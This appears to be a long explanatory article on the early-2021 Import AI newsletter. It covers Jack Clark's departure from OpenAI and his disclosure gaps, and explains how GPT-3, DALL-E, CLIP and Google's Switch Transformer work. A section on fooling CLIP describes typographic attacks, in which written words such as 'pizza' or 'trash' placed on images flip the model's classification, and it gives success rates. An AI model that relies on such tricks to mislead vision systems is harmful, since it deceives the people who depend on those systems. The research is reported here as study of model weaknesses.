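# The Import AI newsletter, January to March 2021

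## Jack Clark leaves OpenAI and keeps writing the newsletter

Import AI is a weekly email newsletter about artificial intelligence research and policy. Jack Clark, a British-born former technology reporter, started it around 2016 and still writes it. In the first three months of 2021 he covered, or sometimes passed over, several events that shaped the following years: OpenAI's first models combining text and images, a Google language model with more than a trillion parameters, the Chinese Wu Dao models, and the final report of a US commission on AI and national security. Clark was policy director of OpenAI, a San Francisco lab, until December 2020, and had left by the time issue 230 went out on 4 January 2021. He was helping to found Anthropic, which was not announced until May.

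Clark studied English literature and creative writing, then covered technology for The Register and Bloomberg, according to *British-born Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark is a multi-billionaire* (Lake, 2026). He joined OpenAI in 2016, when it was less than a year old. In *An Employee Told Me He Was Quitting to Join OpenAI in 2016*, Barr (2025), who was Clark's editor at Bloomberg, recalls telling him that this was a terrible idea. Barr also recalls that when he asked how to get better AI stories, Clark would tell him to "just read the research papers", which Clark does every week for Import AI.

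### How an issue is built

Clark explained in *Import AI 458* (2026) that he reads papers until he feels he understands them, writes a summary and a note on why each one matters, and adds a short piece of fiction. *Import AI 230*, the issue of 4 January 2021, is typical. Each item opens with a headline and usually a flippant one-line comment between ellipses. A few paragraphs on the paper or the deal follow, then in most cases a passage labelled "Why this matters" and a link to the original.

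One item in that issue covers SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests that researchers had launched in early 2019 because systems had already mastered the previous set. Google's system now scored 90, above the human baseline of 89.8. Under the label "Why this matters", Clark argues that once systems have saturated a test, nobody can tell what further progress on it means, so the field needs harder tests and more of them. The label helps anyone rereading the newsletter years later, since it mostly separates his judgements from the news.

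Most issues of early 2021, though not Clark's *Import AI 232*, also carry a section called "AI Policy with Matthew van der Merwe". Van der Merwe wrote it and Clark edited it, "lightly" by his own regular description. In issue 230, it covers a foundation's grants for AI governance and a yearly review of AI safety research. The newsletter's summary of the US commission's final report, in Clark's *Import AI 239*, also appears in this section, so its emphasis reflects van der Merwe's choices more than Clark's.

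The fiction comes last, usually under the heading "Tech Tales", and is often where Clark expresses his worries most openly. The story in issue 230 is set in 2032, when a poisoned idea has spread from machine to machine, causing them to lie, and the cure is to let small children argue with them. Issue 232 has a bleaker story about a schoolboy who uses a text generator to run a fake local news site and smear a classmate. Clark ends each story with a list of "things that inspired" it, which for the second includes a rumour about a real child who had done something similar.

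### GPT-3 and the words needed to follow the newsletter

Clark assumed that his readers knew about GPT-3, a language model. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) had presented it the previous spring. A language model takes in a sequence of tokens, units of text about the size of a word or part of a word, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. During training, an algorithm compares that prediction with the actual next token, then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside the network that determine its output, to make that token more likely. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier language model that used all its parameters on every token.

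GPT-3 is a transformer, like most large models since. For each token, every layer of a transformer calculates how much weight to give the other available tokens and mixes in their information accordingly. In GPT-3, which has 96 layers, a token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it.

People in the field call the amount of calculation all this takes "compute". By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, gives GPT-3's training run as 300 billion tokens. With 175 billion parameters, that comes to 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or roughly 3 × 10²³ operations. Only an organisation with a very large budget for computers could do that in 2020.

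The expense was interesting because people could use GPT-3 for a new task without training it again. Earlier systems usually needed thousands of labelled examples and more training for each task. Brown and colleagues instead put the task in the text they gave GPT-3 to continue, and didn't change the model's parameters. On TriviaQA, a collection of general-knowledge questions, the model got 64.3% right with only an instruction (the "zero-shot" setting), 68.0% with one worked example in the text, and 71.2% with several. Results on other tests were patchier, and the model still struggled with some tests of reading comprehension and inference.

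GPT-3's predecessor, GPT-2, had 1.5 billion parameters and learned from 40 gigabytes of text, while GPT-3 learned from 570 gigabytes. Tamkin, Brundage and colleagues describe the two models as functionally similar in *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), so much of the gain seemed to come from size. If that held, progress would come from whoever could pay for bigger models. Clark returned to this idea often in 2021.

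Clark was close to these events. He wrote the GPT-3 paper with 30 co-authors, including Dario Amodei, whose exit from OpenAI became public first.

### The departures

On 29 December 2020 OpenAI (2020) announced that Amodei, its vice president of research, was leaving after nearly five years. He had told staff earlier that month. He and "a handful of OpenAI colleagues" were planning a new project. The notice does not mention Clark. The only people named are Amodei; chief executive Sam Altman; Ilya Sutskever, who had set the research direction with Amodei; and Mira Murati, who was taking on a wider role across research, product and partnerships.

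The notice contains a hint about motive. The people leaving had told OpenAI that their project would "probably focus less on product development and more on research", and OpenAI had launched its first commercial product, paid access to its language models, only months before. But this is OpenAI's paraphrase of what they planned to do next, and OpenAI did not say in the notice whether they had objected to anything at the company.

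Clark told his readers six days later, in the third item of issue 230. He gave no reason for leaving, but wrote that he had moved on "to work on something new with some colleagues" and that it would be a while before he had much to say about it. Meanwhile, he would keep researching AI assessment, or how to measure what AI systems can do, and would work on AI policy with a range of organisations. He added that Import AI had "always been a personal project" and would keep going.

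On LessWrong, a forum about rationality and the risks of advanced AI, readers discussed the departures under a post titled *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*. One pointed out that Clark and Chris Olah, a researcher known for studying the inner workings of neural networks, had announced their own exits on Twitter. Another took the departures as a reason to think OpenAI's effect on AI risk was worse than they had thought, but was most uncertain about what would happen to Paul Christiano and his team. Christiano then left too. Someone asked what alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend, remained at OpenAI, and was told that Jan Leike had just joined to lead it.

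This was speculation, and nobody in the thread cited a statement from the people who left about why they had gone. The argument about what OpenAI would be like without them was based on who had left. That is reasonable, but it doesn't show that they left because they thought OpenAI was dangerous. Some people on the list had other plans, such as Jacob Jackson, who was leaving to build an image search site.

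The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, whose monthly newsletter follows the growth of large models, gave the departures one line in *January 2021 News* (2021). It lists eight people, including Clark, as leaving, "most for an unspecified new entity", and adds a joking question, "the elves leave Middle Earth"? Six of the eight had co-written the GPT-3 paper, including its first two listed authors, Tom Brown and Ben Mann, so OpenAI had lost a good part of the team behind its best-known model.

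### Anthropic comes into the open

The unspecified entity became public as Anthropic on 28 May 2021, when it announced that it had raised $124 million to build AI systems that are more reliable and easier to interpret and steer (Anthropic, 2021). Dario Amodei was chief executive and his sister Daniela was president. Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn led the investment. Other investors included the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Dustin Moskovitz, a funder of the foundation whose grants van der Merwe had described in issue 230. This announcement does not mention Clark either. The trade publication AI Business, in *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million*, counted at least nine former OpenAI staff besides the Amodeis.

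Readers of Import AI heard about it three days later in *Import AI 251*, where Clark (2021) wrote that he had left OpenAI in December and had since co-founded Anthropic "with a bunch of my most treasured colleagues". Barr counts him as one of seven co-founders. A much later comment on the LessWrong thread estimated, apparently from memory, that 90% of the people discussed there ended up at Anthropic. The exact figure is uncertain, but most of them clearly did.

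Twenty-one weeks separate the two notes. When Anthropic announced its next funding round, it dated its founding to "the beginning of 2021". So from January through March, Clark was writing about large models, the chips they run on and the cost of training them while setting up a company that would depend on all three. Such secrecy is ordinary for a young company, and Clark had at least told his readers that he was doing something new with colleagues, but they did not know enough to take the company into account when they read him.

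### What Clark disclosed about his interests

Clark didn't give readers a rule for disclosing his affiliations, but he usually mentioned them when an item involved an institution he belonged to. In issue 230, he told readers that he co-chaired the AI Index, Stanford University's yearly report on AI progress. In *Import AI 231*, he brought up his own published theory that the pandemic would speed up surveillance technology, with use growing faster in China than in America. He conceded that a new paper on detecting face masks might count against the comparison between the two countries.

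Clark disclosed his ties to the organizations he covered most clearly in *Import AI 234*, from early February. In an item on OpenAI's expansion of its computing cluster to about 7,500 machines, he put an asterisk beside the company's name and a note at the end: "I used to work at OpenAI and no longer work there." Further down, he covered a new project at the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, on how much computing power governments need for AI. He said in the item's second line that he was in the group working on it.

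The OpenAI note is honest, but it omits that Clark left with a group of the company's senior researchers to start another AI company. He has less reason to flatter OpenAI now that he has left, but his role in starting another AI company gives him a different interest in how OpenAI comes across.

Clark was much less consistent about papers he had helped to write. In *Import AI 236*, two weeks after the asterisk, van der Merwe's section summarises a discussion of the capabilities and effects of large language models "between researchers from OpenAI, Stanford's HAI and elsewhere". The discussion is reported in the paper by Tamkin and colleagues, and Clark is the third of its four authors. The first page gives his affiliation as the AI Index, with a footnote saying he did the work while employed at OpenAI. Neither he nor van der Merwe mentioned any of this in the issue. Van der Merwe advised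 interested readers to skip his summary and read the paper itself, "which is short and concise", and passed on its suggestion for further reading, the original GPT-3 paper, which Clark had also co-written.

The missing disclosure matters little for the summary, which is neutral and reports what the participants thought without praising the authors. Anyone who followed the link would also have found Clark's name at the top. But a recommendation in a newsletter carries weight because readers assume the editor chose freely from everything published that week, and here the editor had a stake in the choice. A one-sentence disclosure would have been enough. The lapse may well have been an oversight, since van der Merwe wrote the item, but Clark edited that section and almost certainly recognised the paper.

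The same gap appears on a smaller scale in *Import AI 238* and 239, where Clark mentioned CLIP, an OpenAI model that links images with text, without adding that he co-authored the paper on it. These were passing references, and the omission did readers little harm. Still, someone relying on the newsletter alone would have known that Clark used to work at OpenAI, but would not have learned from these items how much of its recent research he had co-authored.

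### Clark and the newsletter in 2026

Clark's interests are now larger and better known. He became Anthropic's head of public benefit on 11 March 2026, SiliconANGLE reported in *Anthropic launches an institute to tackle AI risks* (2026). In that post he leads the Anthropic Institute, which combines three of the company's research teams: one that probes the limits of its models, one that studies how people use AI, and one that tracks AI's economic effects. Anthropic gave the public policy team to Sarah Heck at the same time. Clark still held the post in late November, when Lake reported that Anthropic's stock market listing had lifted his estimated fortune to $23.3 billion. He has pledged to give away 80% of his shares in the company, though the pledge is revocable, according to the prospectus.

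Clark still calls Import AI his main hobby outside work. In issue 458, he discussed Anthropic at length and identified himself as one of its founders. He also conceded that machines could obviously do all the work of producing the newsletter, but said he had more reason than ever to continue it. The newsletter now offers paid subscriptions, which buy early access to some essays and the right to comment.

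Clark's biographies suggest that the newsletter's audience has grown roughly tenfold, though they probably rely on his own figures. *Jack Clark*, a profile published by the Washington think tank CNAS when he was between jobs, put the readership at "more than ten thousand experts". A later biography on his *About* page gives 70,000 readers a week, and AI for Good's *Commissioner — Jack Clark*, from 2026, gives more than 100,000.

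## DALL-E, CLIP and the neurons that join words and pictures

On 5 January 2021, the day after issue 230 went out, OpenAI announced two multimodal models, which handle more than one kind of data, here text and images. DALL-E makes a picture from a written description. CLIP, whose paper Clark had co-written, scores how well a picture and a piece of text match. His newsletter didn't report either launch, and when CLIP appeared there in March, he wrote as if readers already knew what it was.

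### How DALL-E makes a picture

GPT-3 had shown how much a transformer could learn by predicting the next token of a text. Ramesh, Pavlov and colleagues (2021) applied the same method to pictures in *Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation*. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels consists of 196,608 numbers, three for each pixel, and a transformer that treated every number as a token would need far too much memory to process such a long sequence.

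They therefore began by training a separate network to compress images. Its encoder turns an image into a 32 × 32 grid of tokens, each with one of 8,192 possible values, like words from a vocabulary. Its decoder turns the grid back into pixels. The grid has 1,024 tokens, while the original image is made up of 192 times as many numbers. Compression loses some detail, such as the texture of a cat's fur or the writing on a shop front, but usually preserves the main features.

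They then joined each caption, up to 256 text tokens long, to the 1,024 tokens of its image, and trained a transformer with 12 billion parameters to predict each next token in the combined sequence. They trained it on 250 million image-text pairs from the internet. Because they cared mainly about the pictures, they gave errors on image tokens seven-eighths of the weight. To make a new picture, a user supplies only the caption. The transformer generates image tokens one at a time, each based on the caption and the tokens before it, until the grid is full, and the decoder then turns the grid into pixels.

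Ramesh and colleagues showed DALL-E's pictures of a tapir made of accordion and a baby hedgehog in a Christmas sweater walking a dog, though they conceded that the model's reliability varied. They also had DALL-E make pictures from captions in MS-COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs, and asked people to compare them with pictures by DF-GAN, an earlier system trained on that collection. A majority of five judges chose DALL-E's picture as the more realistic in 90.0% of cases and as the better match for the caption in 93.3%.

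But the percentages measure DALL-E and CLIP together. DALL-E produced 512 candidate images for each caption, and CLIP scored them all to find the best. A single picture from DALL-E would usually have been worse. The training data also included some of the MS-COCO test images, without their captions, but Ramesh and colleagues found that this had no appreciable effect.

Producing tokens one after another is also slow. A single image can take 30 seconds on one graphics chip, for example, according to *Image Generation Models* (2026), a technical history of the field. Later researchers looked for faster methods. One was MaskGIT, a transformer that can use context from every side of a missing token instead of only the tokens before it.

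### How CLIP learns from captions

Most image classifiers of the time learned a fixed list of categories from pictures that people had labelled by hand. The best-known list, from the ImageNet collection, has 1,000 categories, and a system trained on it needed more labelled pictures before it could recognise anything else. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) instead used the text that already accompanies pictures online. They searched for 500,000 words and phrases and took up to 20,000 image-text pairs for each, for 400 million in total.

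OpenAI first trained a model to predict an image's caption word by word. It learned slowly, since people can write almost anything next to a photograph. A simpler model that ignored word order learned to recognise ImageNet's categories three times as fast. OpenAI sped up learning by another factor of four with contrastive training, which gives the model the easier task of matching each image in a batch to its caption.

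CLIP has two parts, an image encoder and a text encoder, and each turns its input into a list of numbers called a vector. The similarity of two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Suppose a batch contains three pairs, and the untidy, half-trained encoders give these invented similarities:

| | "a dog on a beach" | "a red bicycle" | "a birthday cake" |
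|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of the dog | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Photo of the bicycle | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Photo of the cake | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

The three correct pairs lie on the diagonal, and the other six pairings are wrong. To turn the first row into probabilities, the training program first multiplies each similarity by a learned scale factor. With a factor of 10, the scores for the dog photo are 5, 3 and 2. The probability of the right caption is e⁵ / (e⁵ + e³ + e²), or about 0.84. The loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce, is −ln 0.84, or about 0.17. It would be zero if the model gave the right caption a probability of 1.

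The program does the same for the other two rows, and then for the columns, which compare each caption with all three photos. For the dog caption, the scores are 5, 1 and 2, which gives the right photo a probability of about 0.94. The final loss is the average over rows and columns. Reducing it moves the vectors of true pairs closer together and those of mismatched pairs further apart.

Radford and colleagues trained CLIP on batches of 32,768 image-caption pairs, so it had to pick each image's caption from 32,768 candidates. The largest version that used a transformer as its image encoder took 12 days to train on 256 graphics chips.

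After training, CLIP can sort pictures into categories without being given labelled examples of them, which is what "zero-shot" means here. A user writes the possible labels, such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat". The text encoder turns each label into a vector, and CLIP chooses the one whose vector is most similar to the image's. The wording of the labels affects accuracy, and a single word can be ambiguous. ImageNet, for example, uses "crane" for both the bird and the building machine. Putting each label into the phrase "A photo of a…" raised accuracy on ImageNet by 1.3 percentage points, and averaging over 80 such phrases added another 3.5 points.

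The best version of CLIP classified 76.2% of ImageNet images correctly without training on any of the dataset's 1.28 million labelled images. The previous comparable zero-shot attempt had managed 11.5%. CLIP's result matched that of the original ResNet-50, an image network from 2015 that had trained on those labelled images. The best system of any kind had already reached 88.4%, so CLIP's achievement was doing without the labels.

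CLIP did badly on some tasks that people find easy. It was poor at counting objects, and it correctly identified only 88% of the handwritten digits in a standard test, fewer than a very simple statistical method working on the raw pixels. Almost nothing in its training data looked like those digits. Radford and colleagues concluded that CLIP does little to fix the tendency of neural networks to fail on unfamiliar data, and mostly relies on training data so broad that little is unfamiliar. They estimated that reaching the best results across their tests would take around 1,000 times more compute. They also said they had repeatedly checked CLIP against the full test collections during development, which is not quite consistent with zero-shot testing.

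### The bias tests

Anyone can invent categories for CLIP, including bad ones. Radford and colleagues, with Clark tenth of the 12 authors, tried some on 10,000 portraits from FairFace, a collection balanced by race, age and gender. They added seven categories to FairFace's own: four non-human ones, such as "animal" and "gorilla", and three related to crime ("thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person").

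CLIP put 4.9% of the portraits in a non-human category. The rate was 14.4% for Black people and below 8% for every other group. The crime labels followed a different pattern, with CLIP giving them to 24.9% of White people, 24.4% of Indian people, 16.4% of Black people and 1.3% of East Asian people. Men received them more often than women (16.5% against 9.8%).

CLIP misclassified children especially often, putting 35.0% of those aged three to nine in either a crime-related or a non-human category. Adding the label "child" to the list, without changing the model, reduced the figure to 4.3%. CLIP has to choose from the labels it is given, so much of the harm depends on whoever writes them, and that may be someone with no training in machine learning.

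They also gave CLIP photographs of members of the US Congress and a list of 300 occupations. With a strict threshold for accepting a label, the top answers for both sexes were sensible, such as "lawmaker". A looser threshold also produced labels that a developer checking only the top answer would have missed, such as "nanny" and "housekeeper" for women and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men.

In August, *Evaluating CLIP* (Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues, 2021) presented these tests again as a separate paper, with Clark as third of six authors. It also showed that CLIP could pick the right name for a celebrity's photograph 59.2% of the time from 100 names and 43.3% from 1,000, though nobody had trained it to identify faces. Specialised systems did better, but they take effort to build, while a CLIP user only has to type the names. The paper mainly argued that researchers should stop calling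 a model "better" just because it is more accurate, and should consider where people will use it and on whom. It lists Clark's affiliation as the AI Index, notes that he did the work at OpenAI and doesn't mention Anthropic.

All of this work is exploratory, as both papers state. The percentages depend on the labels the researchers chose, so they don't measure how often CLIP would insult people in a real product. They do show that a developer could cause such insults accidentally, which is reason enough to test each use separately.

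### Neurons for Spider-Man and the colour yellow

In 2005, neuroscientists reported that some neurons in the human brain respond to one particular person, such as the actress Halle Berry, whether the subject sees a photograph, a drawing or the written name. Goh, Olah and colleagues found similar neurons in CLIP's image encoder and described them in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, published in the online journal Distill on 4 March 2021.

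A neuron in an artificial network is a unit that outputs a number, and researchers say it "fires" when the number is high. To find out what makes CLIP's neurons fire, Goh and colleagues searched a large collection for the images that produced the highest outputs. They also had a program adjust the pixels of an artificial image, step by step, to push a neuron's output as high as possible. Finally, they turned English words into pictures of text and checked which ones the neuron responded to. One neuron fires for photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him and an image of the word "spider". Another responds to yellow things and to the written words "yellow", "banana" and "lemon". Fortune (2021) reported that the ideal image for a "gold" neuron contained shiny coin-like objects and the word "gold".

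Such examples are easy to cherry-pick, but the researchers also classified a sample of 50 neurons from one late layer. They judged 76% to be interpretable, found that 18% responded to several unrelated things, and could not make sense of the remaining 6%. With so few neurons, the margin of error for the interpretable share runs from 64% to 88%. The classification also relied on the researchers' own judgement.

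The researchers examined a Donald Trump neuron more closely by labelling about 650 images that made it fire to different degrees. More than 90% of the images that produced the strongest responses were related to Trump. The neuron also fired, more weakly, for close associates such as Mike Pence. CLIP represents most of the people it can recognise with a combination of neurons rather than a dedicated one. It can represent emotions this way too. For example, "bored" was mainly a combination of a "relaxed" neuron and a "grumpy" one.

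A catalogue of individual neurons gives an incomplete account of what CLIP can do. The model could often tell that a photograph came from San Francisco, and sometimes from which neighbourhood, but OpenAI researchers could not find a San Francisco neuron. They suspected that the information was spread across many neurons in a more complicated way.

Examining CLIP's neurons turned up some ugly associations. One neuron responded to words about terrorism and also to "Islam" and "Muslim", and another fired for both dark-skinned people and gorillas. The second finding fits the FairFace results well, though nobody showed that this neuron caused them. By looking inside the model, researchers may find associations they hadn't thought to test for.

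### Fooling CLIP with a pen

Radford, who developed CLIP, had noticed that it was learning to read. If a neuron responds to both a thing and its written name, the name alone might make CLIP identify an image as that thing. Goh and colleagues called using text this way a typographic attack. They stuck handwritten labels on household objects and found that CLIP often classified the objects by their labels. In a digital version, they wrote "pizza" eight times over a photograph of a chihuahua. CLIP's top answer changed from "Chihuahua", at 17.5%, to "pizza", at 83.7%.

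They then ran the attack automatically on 1,000 ImageNet images, using a simple classifier built on CLIP's neurons. Adding the word "trash" made it classify 95.4% of them as a waste container. "Shark" worked on 62.2%, and dollar signs made it classify 36.4% as piggy banks. The added text covered only about 7 to 8% of the pixels. They had picked words that looked likely to work, so an arbitrary word would probably do worse. Goh and colleagues noted that a six-year-old could carry out this attack, whereas earlier attacks on image classifiers usually required a computer to calculate a special pattern.

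Contrastive training is still in use in models such as Google's SigLIP 2, released in 2025, which also learns by matching images with text but scores each pair separately and adds other training tasks. Misleading text in an image can still fool some newer models that attach this kind of encoder to a language model. Researchers who study how models work internally have largely moved from single neurons to patterns across many neurons, and the San Francisco puzzle was a sign that they would have to. In 2024 Olah's team at Anthropic found a pattern in one of the company's Claude models that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and photographs.

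### What Import AI printed

Issue 231 came out six days after the launch, but neither it nor the next six issues had an item on DALL-E or CLIP. The only mention is in issue 234, from early February, in an item about German police using synthetic images to infiltrate abuse forums. Clark gives DALL-E as an example of software that makes "stylized cartoons", though it could also imitate photographs.

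Clark first mentioned CLIP in issue 238, on 1 March, naming it in passing as a recent model trained on both text and images. A week later, he compared it with M6, a Chinese multimodal model, and complained that the M6 paper did not discuss bias. The complaint was fair, but he didn't mention the pages of bias tests in the CLIP paper, which would have made a good contrast. In issue 240, writing about the AI Index, he regretted that researchers mostly check models for bias with one-off analyses because few standard tests exist, without citing his own work on CLIP as an example.

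Clark also did not cover the neurons paper in issues 239, 240 and 241, the three published after it. He was interested in interpretability, and in issue 231 he had recommended a tool for looking at the neurons of language models, which he compared to "big aliens" whose thinking nobody yet understood. He gave no reason in these issues for leaving out either the launches or the neurons paper.

Others did cover them. Gwern listed both launches in his January newsletter. In *March 2021 News* (2021), he put the neurons paper first among the AI links and asked, "Is there anything CLIP can't do?" Axios' *Seeing like an AI* (2021) reported the neurons on the day the paper came out, but wrongly described CLIP as able to write descriptions of images, when it can only choose among descriptions it is given.

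The first Import AI item built around CLIP, in *Import AI 240*, links to a Twitter thread by someone who had combined CLIP with StyleGAN, an image generator, to make cartoon ponies resembling Billie Eilish, Beyoncé and Justin Bieber. In combinations like this, CLIP scores how well each picture fits a written phrase, and a program adjusts the generator's input to raise the score. Clark doesn't explain the method, but under "Why this matters" he predicts that "endless, generative and recombinative media" will reshape the century.

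Clark (2021) does not discuss CLIP or DALL-E in *Import AI 241*, though he lists "progress in multimodal learning" among the inspirations for the closing story. He returned to CLIP in issue 256, in July, with an item on the art people were making with it.

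## The Switch Transformer, Wu Dao and the growth of large models

Clark skipped the launches of DALL-E and CLIP, but he gave a full item to the Switch Transformer, which Google presented about a week later. Its largest version had 1.6 trillion parameters, nine times as many as GPT-3. Clark covered it in issue 232, on 18 January, as a sign that AI was turning into an industry, an argument he returned to repeatedly that winter. In March the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a research institute, presented its own family of large models, called Wu Dao.

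### How a mixture of experts works

A transformer layer first mixes information between tokens, then processes each token separately with a feed-forward network. In a "dense" model such as GPT-3, every token goes through the same network, so a bigger network means more calculation for every token. In *Switch Transformers*, Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021) replaced some of these networks with sets of parallel ones, called experts, and added a small router that sends each token to one expert. Adding experts increases the number of parameters but hardly changes the calculation per token.

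This kind of design, called a mixture of experts, goes back to 1991. When Shazeer used it for language in 2017, he and his co-authors thought the router had to send each token to at least two experts, because it couldn't learn to choose without comparing them. One turned out to be enough. In a test with 128 experts and no spare capacity, the one-expert design took 62.8 hours to reach a set quality, while the two-expert design took 80.1. With twice the capacity, the two-expert design was slightly faster.

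In a layer with four experts, A to D, the router gives each expert a score for the current token and turns the scores into probabilities, as CLIP does with captions. If the scores are 2, 1, 0 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.61, 0.22, 0.08 and 0.08. The token goes to A, and the layer multiplies A's output by 0.61. Because the output depends on that probability, the training algorithm can calculate whether a higher or lower probability would have reduced the error, and adjust the router accordingly.

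The model runs on Google's own chips, which require fixed sizes, so each expert has a set number of places in every batch. That number is the tokens in the batch divided by the number of experts, times a "capacity factor" that the developers choose. Suppose a batch has eight tokens, and the router sends four to A, two to B, and one each to C and D:

| Capacity factor | Places per expert | Tokens without a place | Empty places |
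|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| 2.0 | 4 | 0 | 8 |

Tokens without a place skip the expert and go on to the next layer as they are. Empty places waste memory and calculation. The best remedy is to spread the tokens evenly, so Fedus and colleagues added a penalty to the training loss:

penalty = 0.01 × N × (f₁P₁ + f₂P₂ + … + f_N P_N)

Here N is the number of experts, f is the share of tokens that each one receives, and P is the average probability the router gives it. In the example, the shares are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125. If the average probabilities are 0.4, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.15, the sum in brackets is 0.3125 and the penalty is 0.0125. With an even spread, the penalty would be 0.01. The training algorithm can't adjust the shares directly, since they change in jumps as tokens switch experts, but it can lower the probabilities of the busiest experts. In practice,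 usually less than 1% of tokens went without a place.

This switching can make training unstable, especially with the less precise 16-bit numbers that developers use to save time. In one test, training failed when the model used 16-bit numbers throughout. The model trained normally, and just as fast, when the researchers used 32-bit numbers only for the router's calculations.

### A trillion parameters, but not a bigger GPT-3

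Google compared the Switch models with T5, its existing family of dense models. A Switch model with 64 experts matched the 223-million-parameter T5-Base in a seventh of the training time, using the same 32 chip cores and the same amount of calculation per token. It also learned 2.5 times as fast as T5-Large, which does 3.5 times as much calculation per token. A multilingual Switch model predicted text better than its T5 counterpart in all 101 languages tested.

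The gains shrank as the experts multiplied, however. T5-Base had a loss of 1.636. Adding experts until the model had 1.1 billion parameters cut that to 1.505, and going on to 7.4 billion cut it to 1.432. Doubling the size again, to 14.7 billion, brought it down only to 1.427. For their two largest models, Fedus and colleagues therefore also changed other dimensions of the network:

| Model | Parameters | Experts | Operations per sequence | Loss after 500,000 steps |
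|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-XXL | 13 billion | none | 8.7 trillion | 1.095 |
| Switch-XXL | 395 billion | 64 | 8.7 trillion | 1.008 |
| Switch-C | 1.6 trillion | 2,048 | 0.89 trillion | 1.043 |

Switch-C, the model with 1.6 trillion parameters, reached a given loss four times as fast as T5-XXL with the same compute budget. It does only about a tenth as much calculation per sequence as T5-XXL, which by simple proportion is the workload of a dense model with about 1.3 billion parameters. GPT-3 uses all 175 billion of its parameters on every token, so by this measure it is more than 100 times as big as Switch-C. Neither measure is enough alone, since extra parameters do help a model store what it learns, but having nine times as many parameters as GPT-3 does not make Switch-C a ninefold advance.

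Switch-XXL, the smaller of the two Switch models, had a lower loss than Switch-C and scored higher on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, with 89.6 against 87.7. Its training was sometimes unstable, and the researchers stopped it early. On SuperGLUE it scored 87.5, below the dense T5's 89.3, though it had been trained on only about half as much text.

Google trained the Switch models to fill in missing words and then, unlike OpenAI with GPT-3, trained them further for particular tasks. Even so, Switch-XXL answered only 47.5% of the TriviaQA questions correctly, while GPT-3 answered 64.3% when given just an instruction. The two teams may have used different parts of the test, but the scores are no evidence that Google had overtaken OpenAI.

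### What Clark made of it

Clark correctly described the central idea, which was that Google had added parameters to the network while keeping compute constant. He then described the new models as far larger than GPT-3, without adding that the comparison is misleading because the extra parameters did not increase compute.

He also wrote that Switch systems outperformed T5 "consistently" on tests including GLUE, SQuAD, Winogrande and ARC. That is nearly true. In the paper's results table, which covers 11 tests at two model sizes, Switch scored higher in 19 of the 22 comparisons. The other three are all on ARC, a set of school science questions that Clark had named as an example. On the easy questions, the smaller Switch model won by 61.3 to 56.7, but the larger one lost by 68.8 to 66.0. On the hard questions, the smaller one lost by 35.5 to 32.8 and the larger one tied. Fedus and colleagues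 note the exception in their text, though a journal published the final version in 2022, so Clark may have read slightly different wording.

His remark that distilling the models "seems to work" is also generous. Distillation trains a small model to imitate a large one. Google could shrink a Switch model by up to 99% this way, but the small model kept only about 30% of the large one's improvement over T5.

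Under "Why this matters", Clark wrote that studies like this give a sense of the limits of scaling, and that "there don't seem to be many yet". The paper describes several: shrinking returns from more experts, unstable training, and better prediction that did not always lead to better test scores. None of these was an absolute limit, and later models kept improving with scale, so his broader judgement has held up well. Mentioning them would still have given readers a better idea of the work ahead.

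He ended by calling the training of such systems an "intrinsically political act", or something close to it. His argument was that a tiny set of people with a lot of capital were training systems on slices of the internet and deploying them widely. The argument is brief and could also apply to a search engine. It is strongest on the choice of data, because whoever picks the text influences the model's output for all its users, who have no say in the choice.

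### Industrialization

Clark called the larger change "industrialization", meaning AI's move from small research projects to large, costly and predictable engineering. Its raw material was text, such as The Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection that Clark had covered in issue 231. The Pile draws on scientific papers, computer code, patents, court opinions, film subtitles and the emails of the bankrupt energy company Enron. EleutherAI, a research collective that wanted to build an open copy of GPT-3, assembled it. Clark praised the group for examining biases in the data. He also noticed from the acknowledgements that Google had supplied some of the computing power, and wondered whether that meant Google would support whatever people did with the finished model.

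Clark returned to the question in issue 241, when EleutherAI released models of 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. According to him, Google was by then giving the group hundreds of thousands of dollars' worth of compute a month. Google's own ethics researchers, meanwhile, had published work on the dangers of such models. "Factories are opinions", he wrote, meaning that a company also takes a position when it lends out its data centres. Some readers thought he was judging who deserved access to compute. He replied that he was unsure whether anyone should replicate GPT-3, and that he objected to outsiders being unable to tell who at Google was making the decision. The complaint is fair, though he had a stake in who else could build such a model, since he had co-authored the GPT-3 paper and was setting up a rival lab.

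Bryan Catanzaro, who led applied deep learning research at the chip maker Nvidia, told the technology site The Next Platform that within five years a company might spend a billion dollars on compute time to train a single language model. He reasoned that one model could do so many jobs that it might bring in several billion. In issue 236, in February, Clark used this prediction to set out his argument most fully. Researchers had found "scaling laws", regular relationships between a model's performance and its size, data and compute, which made a large investment less risky. Companies could therefore spend heavily on one model, while governments and universities were used to spreading their money over many small projects.

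The site's calculations in *The Billion Dollar AI Problem That Just Keeps Scaling* make the forecast look easier to meet than it was. Nvidia's supercomputer Selene consisted of 280 machines at about $199,000 each, and networking and storage brought the total to roughly $85 million. A billion dollars would buy 12 Selenes, or six after an upgrade that Nvidia mentioned once the article was written. But that is the price of owning the computers, or of renting them for three years, and a training run may occupy them for only a few months, so spending a billion dollars on compute time for one model is a much higher threshold.

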